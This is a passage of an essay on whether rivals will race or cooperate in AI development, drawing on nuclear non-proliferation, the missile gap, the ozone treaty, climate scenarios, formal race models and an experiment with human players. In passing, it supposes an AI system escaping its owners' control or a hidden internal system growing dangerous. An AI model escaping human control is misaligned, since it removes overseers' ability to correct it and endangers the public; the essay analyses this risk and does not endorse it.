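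The statistics on the treaty's later effect are mixed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. As with the hypothetical AI treaty, the countries that signed may already have differed from the rest, since a government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by joining. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing countries that were about equally likely to ratify. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 6.65% for a non-member. Their correction depends on measuring how much each government wanted the bomb, which is difficult because governments that want one have good reason to hide it.

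Alliances fit the early record better. Of the CIA's eight countries, Canada, Italy, West Germany and Japan had American military protection, and all four abstained from building nuclear weapons. Only Sweden abstained among the four without protection. Eight cases are not many, however, and protection was clearly not enough by itself, since Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies. Protection may also have worked partly because the United States could threaten to withdraw it. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy concludes from West Germany's nuclear ambitions between 1954 and 1969 that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally to keep it from getting the bomb.

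Cost probably discouraged governments that were already unsure. The CIA estimated that reaching a first test would cost $140–180 million for a programme producing one or two weak bombs a year, and $600–700 million for one producing 15 to 30. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. The CIA expected these costs to deter most European countries, for which a token force would be of little use against the Soviet Union. But cost did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, which were much poorer than Sweden or Italy.

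American sanctions against nuclear proliferation became important only from the mid-1970s. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), reviewing a book on the subject by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, mostly accept that the sanctions worked. But one of the reviewers, Julia Macdonald, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology began restricting sales at about the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Most plausibly, alliances, cost and lack of interest kept the number of nuclear-armed states low in the 1960s, and the treaty, sanctions and export controls helped to keep it low afterwards.

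Andrew Coe, another of the reviewers, gives more credit to cooperation between the superpowers. He argues that if the United States had let its allies get the bomb, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies get it too. Neither side would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so they did better by jointly opposing all new nuclear states. In 1963 the CIA thought the Soviet wish to stop the spread was too weak to change Soviet policy much, but five years later both countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The CIA underestimated cooperation but still forecast the number of nuclear states well, because it was right about how few countries wanted the bomb.

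### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" was an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

The table compares three American forecasts with what the Soviet Union had. The 1957 figures come from Yusuf. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the figures for the end of 1960, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* contains the later forecast for mid-1961.

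| Forecast made | For | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| Early 1960, by the CIA | end of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| Early 1960, by all the agencies | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |

The gap was in America's favour, and the Arms Control Association adds that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union in this period.

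An internal history by the CIA (1975) praises the estimates of late 1959 and early 1960 for realistically forecasting when Soviet missile deployment would begin, but those estimates were at least 35 times too high about how many missiles would follow. The CIA based its number on an "orderly" production rate, a guess about what Soviet factories would be told to do. The Soviet leadership chose to deploy very few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. The Americans misjudged Soviet strength because they misjudged Soviet intentions, assuming that a rival able to race would do so.

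The agencies corrected the error once they could see the missile sites. By September 1961 they had positively identified deployment complexes for the first time, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) calls its conclusions firmer than those of any earlier estimate on the subject.

Accounts differ on how much the bad forecasts contributed to the arms race. Yusuf argues that exaggerated estimates of Soviet forces gave the American security establishment a reason to build a much larger arsenal than deterrence required, although they also strengthened the case for arms control. A 1968 draft in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* acknowledges that the estimates contributed to the crisis, "but they did not cause it". That conclusion obviously served the CIA's interests, but it is partly right, because Air Force intelligence circulated higher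 numbers within the government throughout, and politicians who wanted more missiles could choose among those numbers.

In a stag hunt, a state that mistakenly believes its rival is already racing has enough reason to start racing itself. If the rival then sees the new missiles and responds, the mistaken forecast begins to look correct.

Intelligence agencies have also underestimated other countries' nuclear progress. Yusuf notes that American analysts thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and repeated this in a report issued five days before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. They also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium because they thought its uranium programme was years behind, but the bomb used uranium.

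### Forecasts that change behaviour

A warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), Miller argues that this happened after China's nuclear test in 1964. American officials feared that other countries would follow China one after another. Only India built an arsenal in response, and Miller thinks this was largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to prevent it. In *Nuclear Dominoes, U.S. Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015), he argues that the same fear led the United States to drop plans to share nuclear weapons with its allies and to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

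President Johnson set up a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Chinese test, and its chairman opened by asking whether that spread might be inevitable. The *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* concluded that it was not, and that a major American effort could halt or slow it.

Coe objects, with good reason, that the United States stopped most countries from getting the bomb even after several others had, which suggests that each new nuclear state did not put that much pressure on the rest. If one country's getting the bomb was never very likely to lead others to follow, Miller's explanation gives the warnings too much credit. The CIA's calm forecast of June 1963 supports Coe's view.

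Predictions can also encourage what they predict. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that calling proliferation in the Middle East unavoidable gives governments there an excuse to pursue nuclear weapons themselves.

Such forecasts are hard to judge because publishing them can change the outcome. Suppose an outcome has an 80% chance if nobody expects it, and every ten points of publicly forecast probability prompt enough preventive effort to lower the real chance by five points. If the public forecast is *f*, the real chance is 80% − 0.5*f*. An expert who publishes 80% causes the real chance to fall to 40% and looks like an alarmist. Only a forecast of about 53% remains correct after people have heard it, because 80 − 0.5 × 53 is also about 53.

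When people imitate what they expect others to do, forecasting a race makes one more likely rather than less likely. Suppose the chance of a race is 20% if nobody expects one, and rises by five percentage points for every ten points in the published forecast. A forecast of 80% then produces a real chance of 60%, while a forecast of 40% would have produced a 40% chance and been correct. If people respond strongly enough to forecasts, more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling, as in the stag hunt.

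AI forecasts could encourage cooperation or discourage it. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues might help bring about the pause they want, or might persuade a government that its rival is close to superintelligence and that there is no time to negotiate. Scoring the forecast afterwards would not show which effect it had, because a race that would have happened anyway looks the same as one the forecast encouraged.

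### The ozone treaty

Companies once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without any rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, in which production grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060 the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer. In reality, international agreements had largely ended production of the chemicals by 2009.

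Cooperation went further than the negotiators had planned. As signed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Within five years, governments had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, told the NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the protocol to work so well, and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". One scientist's recollection is weak evidence of what people generally expected, but the governments' revisions also suggest that cooperation exceeded expectations.

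Several things made the Montreal Protocol an easier agreement than most. A few chemical companies made much of the world's supply of CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out brought little advantage. A fund paid poorer countries to switch. For a country like the United States, the expected cost of skin cancer was so large that cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if others did less, so it had little reason to cheat from the start.

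Comparing the simulated world with the real one overstates what the treaty achieved, though probably not by enough to make the achievement small. The simulation assumes that 3% growth continues for decades while the ozone layer collapses, and that no government or company reacts. In practice, some countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans before 1987, and others would surely have acted well before 2065. Like the AI dates that assume no slowdown, the simulation describes what the technology would do if nobody held back.

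### Rivalry in climate models

Climate researchers run their models on several possible futures instead of trying to predict whether countries will cooperate. Five of these futures, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, describe how population, technology, trade and politics might develop up to 2100. Their designers gave them no probabilities. In the third, SSP3 or "regional rivalry", nationalism grows, governments put their own security and food supply first, trade barriers rise and technology improves slowly. The world has more than 12 billion people by 2100, compared with about 7 billion in the most cooperative pathway.

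To turn each story into numbers, modelling teams first calculate emissions without any new climate policy. Then they set a target for the extra heat that greenhouse gases may trap in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, and use the model to find the cheapest way of meeting it. A target of 2.6 roughly corresponds to keeping warming below 2°C. The teams also specify how soon countries act together. In the most cooperative pathway, all regions join a common climate policy from 2020, while in SSP3 rich regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poor ones between 2030 and 2050.

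In SSP3, none of the models could reach the 2.6 W/m² target, and the lowest they could reach was 3.4. In the cooperative pathway they reached 2.6, and later a stricter target of 1.9. Meeting the Paris Agreement's goals therefore depends on politics as well as technology and cost, and a reader can reject the political assumption without rejecting the rest of the model.

The result still doesn't show the effect of rivalry alone, because SSP3 combines late cooperation with a large population and slow innovation, each of which makes a strict target harder to meet. To isolate rivalry, a team would have to change only the dates at which countries join. "Could not reach" means that the model found no solution within its own limits, such as how fast energy systems can change. Meeting the target might still be physically possible.

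An AI forecaster could copy the method by publishing one date for a race and another for a joint slowdown. But rivalry would be harder to represent for AI than for climate. In the climate models, the rivalry scenario, SSP3, mostly makes progress slower and more expensive. An AI race might speed up progress because rivals spend more, or slow it down because they stop sharing research and chips, so it is unclear whether the forecaster should move the race date earlier or later.

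### How AI differs

Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. A trained AI system is a file, so a government that steals one can easily copy it and run as many copies as its chips allow. A country's late start therefore protects the world less than it did in the 1960s. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and they are easier to control. In 1963 the CIA already described natural uranium as considerably easier to get than before, whereas today one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Better algorithms could erode this advantage.

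The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted less than four years, from the December 1957 estimate to the September 1961 estimate. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an error of that length about a rival's AI could outlast the whole period in which a slowdown was possible. Photographs of a data centre also reveal much less than photographs of a missile site, because they don't show how capable the AI inside is, so estimates of China's position are especially uncertain.

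Private companies made CFCs, as they make frontier AI, but CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry, and their makers could profit from the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable substitute to sell. Governments that wanted to slow AI development would have to restrain some of the most valuable companies in the world before the damage was as visible as the ozone hole, which scientists reported two years before the Montreal Protocol.

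Climate policy has to change power stations, cars and farms in every country over decades. An AI agreement might need to bind only two governments and a few companies, which should make it easier to negotiate. But a single developer that ignores the agreement might build the system it was meant to prevent, whereas a country that ignores a climate agreement adds only its own emissions.

The nuclear, missile and ozone cases all turned out better than the best-known forecasts, so AI forecasters might also be too gloomy about cooperation, but four hand-picked cases cannot show how often forecasters make that mistake. The nuclear and missile cases are famous because the alarm was false, and the ozone case because the treaty worked. The climate pathways have no outcome yet. Estimating a rate would require a list of forecasts drawn up before knowing how they turned out, including forgotten forecasts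 of agreements that never happened.

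## When do rivals race, and when do they hold back?

Besides studying history, economists and political scientists have tried to work out when rivals cooperate by specifying what each one wants and calculating what it would then do. Their models show what the probability of a slowdown in AI development depends on, including how dangerous AI is, how much one developer gains at another's expense, and whether rivals can see each other's progress. The models can't give the probability itself.

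### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The other teams never finish, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

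A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so every team chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1.

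Having more teams reduces safety, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. More enmity between teams also reduces safety, because losing is worse. A higher *μ* increases safety, because skill then matters more and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1.5.

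| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so disasters happen when every team is weak, because one of them still wins. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

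Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI, so only the directions of these effects are useful. The model also rules out restraint by assumption. Teams must race, and each chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can reward another for being careful.

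### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins, but research is seldom so predictable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker of two states can win by luck. How often this happens depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50.

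Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. It also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. A race in which states do not know even their own capability is still at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

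The atomic bomb is their main illustration of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, even though some of its physicists were still slightly worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would explain the hurry just as well.

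In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. On that timeline, AI would be an early, indecisive race in which openness reduces risk. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the race is in a late stage, and under the same model, publishing capabilities could make it more dangerous.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other, so one firm's restraint can depend on the other's.

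Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if the firms pause, the existing AI remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

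A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, which in this model means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, each firm's profit grows by *g*(*α* − *β*) a year.

The simplest case has a constant hazard above the threshold and two firms that start exactly on it. Let *g* = 0.5, *α* − *β* = 0.10 and the discount rate, by which firms value future profits less than present ones, be 0.12. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two futures are worth:

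- **Pacing:** 1 / (0.12 − 0.05) = 14.3
- **Racing:** 1 / (0.12 − 0.10 + hazard)

Racing is worth 20 when the hazard, the yearly chance of losing everything, is 3%, and 10 when it is 8%. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 5%, which equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra yearly growth from racing. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is at least as large as the yearly growth the firms would give up.

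This only compares what the firms get if both race with what they get if both pace. Each firm's own choice also depends on a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* = 0.20 and *β* = 0.10, that cutoff is 10%, and there are three regions.

| Yearly hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5–10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount. "Only racing" means that firms starting from a tie on the threshold do not pace forever in any equilibrium where they respond only to current capabilities and the threshold. "Only pacing" means that always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

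The coordination failure occurs in the middle region. At a hazard of 8%, two racing firms have a 55% chance of disaster within ten years, and each would be better off if both paced. But a firm that slows down alone gains no safety, because its rival's AI determines the risk. A firm with a small lead can gain a short period of safety by pacing until its rival catches up, but it may still do better by racing. In one example from the paper, the leader gets 0.3396 from pacing first and 0.3448 from racing immediately. Above the upper cutoff, such a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

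The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with how much a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits. Firms that mostly win customers from each other can remain stuck in a race at hazard levels where less direct competitors would slow down.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer to race, so they have no coordination problem. At a 3% hazard, the chance of disaster within ten years is still 26%. The public might find that risk unacceptable even when the firms do not, because the firms in the model consider only their lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to others, they would start to pace at a lower hazard.

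Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, mainly because firms then give up less growth by pacing. Faster profit growth has the opposite effect. If racing added 30 percentage points to yearly growth instead of five, the hazard would have to reach 30% a year before profit alone favoured pacing. The model is less reliable at such rates because it assumes that growth never ends and that firms discount the future faster than profits grow, but the result suggests that a boom makes restraint harder.

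Firms can also race for so long that they no longer want to pause. With an 8% hazard, tied firms above the threshold prefer to pause if the threshold will catch up within about three years. If it will take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because a pause freezes their profits and leaves the hazard in place. With *g* = 0.5, each year of racing adds a year to the wait, so after a little more than three years, two firms that should have paced from the start would no longer agree to pause.

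In the middle region, either racing or pacing could be stable, so a forecaster who knew the hazard, the profits and the speed of safety research exactly still couldn't say which the firms would do. With *g* = 0.5, a capability that is two years away if the firms race is four years away if they pace.

### Hidden models

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a fixed lag, *L*. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too but cannot undo the lead, and the cheating firm keeps the extra profit until a disaster happens.

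The longer the lag, the more tempting it is to cheat. Below the lower cutoff, firms will not pace jointly, however short the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, they can do so however long it is. Between the two, they can pace jointly only if the lag *L* is short enough. With the numbers above, they can do so at a hazard of 8% if the lag is at most about eleven years. At 6% the limit is about three years, and at 5% any lag is too long. All these rates are slow for AI. If every yearly rate, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the three-year limit would fall to less than four months.

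As a remedy, the paper suggests that firms commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues warn against openness, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how recklessly to race. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to detect cheating. Whether openness is safer therefore depends on whether the rivals have an understanding to enforce. Developers who are trying to hold back together need to know how close they are to each other, but developers with no such understanding could be better off not knowing.

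During the lag, an AI company can use a hidden system to speed up its research, and could lose control of it. The model leaves out both possibilities by assuming that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Faster research would make cheating more attractive, while the risk of losing control would make it more dangerous to the cheat, so it isn't clear how including both would change the result.

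### Could a moratorium be in a country's own interest?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, gives the simplest reply to critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, who often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country gets 0 if both sides pause. If the country breaks the pause, it builds superintelligence alone and either wins, gaining *W*, or causes a catastrophe, losing *D*. It does better to keep the pause if the probability of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

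This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a country whose rival is keeping the pause is not about to lose. The harm from losing does affect how sure the country must be that its rival has paused. Another weakness is that the threshold depends on how much a decision-maker values winning. One commenter pointed out that someone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

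Roussel and colleagues give more detailed conditions for two states that may differ in capability. Each state either races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. They measure how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is, so a value of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and luck matters fairly little. The leader in the table would win 88% of the time if both states paused.

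| How costly a catastrophe must be for a state to pause | Evenly matched states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | any cost | 3.6 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Evenly matched states both race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt. When one state is ahead, there can also be an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". At a cost of 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake.

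A joint pause holds here even if a catastrophe is much less bad than the forum post requires. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, the post's formula requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, while the table's threshold for evenly matched states is only 1.6. Much of the difference comes from what "pause" means. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, with complete safety, when both pause, which is closer to a successful safety programme than to a moratorium. A state that expected the pause to last indefinitely, or to leave some risk afterwards, would have more reason to break it. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI.

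Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes opinion polls, warnings from scientists, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order, so the trend in the United States is less clear than they suggest.

The argument for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a race is dangerous in three ways. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it would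 have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries.

They give an example in which racing would still be rational. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If an agreement included inspections that reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, stopping would be the safer choice. Counting any benefit from winning would push the required figure lower.

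The argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. A government that expected a large but indecisive advantage would have less reason to race, but its rivals would also have less reason to attack, so it might still see a race as worth the risk. The third danger is also a weaker deterrent than the other two, because a leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power at home. Both papers treat a country as a single player, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their paper.

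In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Philip Root (2026) similarly found that adding the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### The case for speed, or for a lead

Some experts think slowing down could be the more dangerous course. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period, and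 AGI could then help governments avoid wars nobody wants by predicting, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Her case assumes that governments and leading companies can roughly judge how capable each other's systems are from published tests or the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a country may benefit from secrecy, since being open while its rival is not could put it at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Shortening such a long period of uncertainty could do a lot of good, but if AGI is likely within a few years, there is much less uncertainty to remove and less time to make the systems safe.

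Most of the benefit she describes comes from openness, which does not require speed. Governments could also publish test results and track computing power during a slowdown. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness late in a close race between hostile states makes disaster more likely, which is a further reason for doubt. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, sees speed as the problem because it rewards developers who cut corners. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

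The case for keeping a lead has more support from formal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, and a lead of at least *e* makes it completely safe. Anyone who thinks the leader would use superintelligence better than its rival has a second reason to protect the lead. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority, but by September 2026 he was calling for pacing.

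But a lead can also provoke the laggard into taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile laggard may use it while still behind, and in that case catching up can reduce the shared danger. China arguably fits the second description better. If so, measures that keep it just behind the United States could increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

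The leader may also be unable to pace and keep its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader lets it. An American offer to slow down only if China stayed behind would be a different deal, and China would have less reason to accept it. The leader may instead be able to trade for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous one. When the rewards of leading are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

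### Unequal harm, third parties and disagreement

All these models simplify the disaster, and their conclusions depend on how they do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms equally. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, a firm could make itself safer by slowing down alone and would not need to trust its rival. Many ordinary AI failures are of this kind, but the loss of control over a superintelligence presumably is not. Cooperation may be hardest when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, because then neither firm has much reason to slow down.

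Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state's own precautions then protect it less and it takes fewer of them. In reply to a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author reached a more hopeful conclusion. If a second superintelligence would add a second chance of catastrophe, a country might prefer not to build one even when its rival does. The first result is about how carefully states race, and the second is about whether they race at all.

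Most of the models also have only two players. If two American firms slow down but a third developer does not, they are safe only until it catches up. Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind, as the AI Futures Project's August index suggested, and keep racing while the American firms move at half speed. The Chinese developers would catch up in eight months, or later if their progress depends on American progress, as Kokotajlo believes. A pact between American companies could still be useful for a while, but the models give little reason to expect it to last unless China joins or falls further behind.

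The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone knows the hazard. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 10%, if one firm believes the hazard is 3% and the other believes it is 8%, both race. The first races because it thinks the danger is small. The second would rather both paced, but it races too because it cannot make itself safe alone. Their average estimate is 5.5%, and two firms that both held that estimate could have paced. With more developers, at least one is more likely to be optimistic enough to race.

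Experience would do little to settle the disagreement. Five years of racing would pass without a disaster 86% of the time if the hazard rate were 3% a year, and 67% of the time if it were 8%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give 8% a 44% chance after five years without a disaster. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, but in these models it comes too late to help anyone cooperate.

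## What happens when people play out an AI race?

In a theoretical model, players work out their best strategy without mistakes, but real people may not. Researchers have therefore tested how people, and later language models, play a simplified AI race for points. Others have run role-playing exercises in which experts act out an AI crisis.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to run imaginary companies competing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, paired players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned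 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A winner or tied player, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

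Here is a short race with a maximum risk of 60%. Player B starts with Safe and then copies whatever A did in the previous round.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5 | 5 |
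| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

If the race ends here, A wins the prize and has 108.4 points. A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so the chance of a setback is three fifths of 60%, or 36%, and A's expected score is 69.4 points. B is certain to keep 6.6 points. If B had also chosen Unsafe in round 5, the two would have tied, each with an expected score of 37.1 points. If both had chosen Safe throughout, each would have had 55 points with no risk of a setback.

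Both A and B had good reason to choose Unsafe in round 5. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a five-round race, that choice earns 106.4 points unless there is a setback. The chance of a setback is 12%, so the choice is worth 93.6 points on average, compared with 55 for staying Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it is worth 87.2. The rules therefore make always choosing Safe a losing strategy at every level of risk in the experiment.

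### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by having them choose among six gambles, did not predict their choices in the game.

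The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and recruited it separately. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Nationality did not predict people's choices in the researchers' analysis, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

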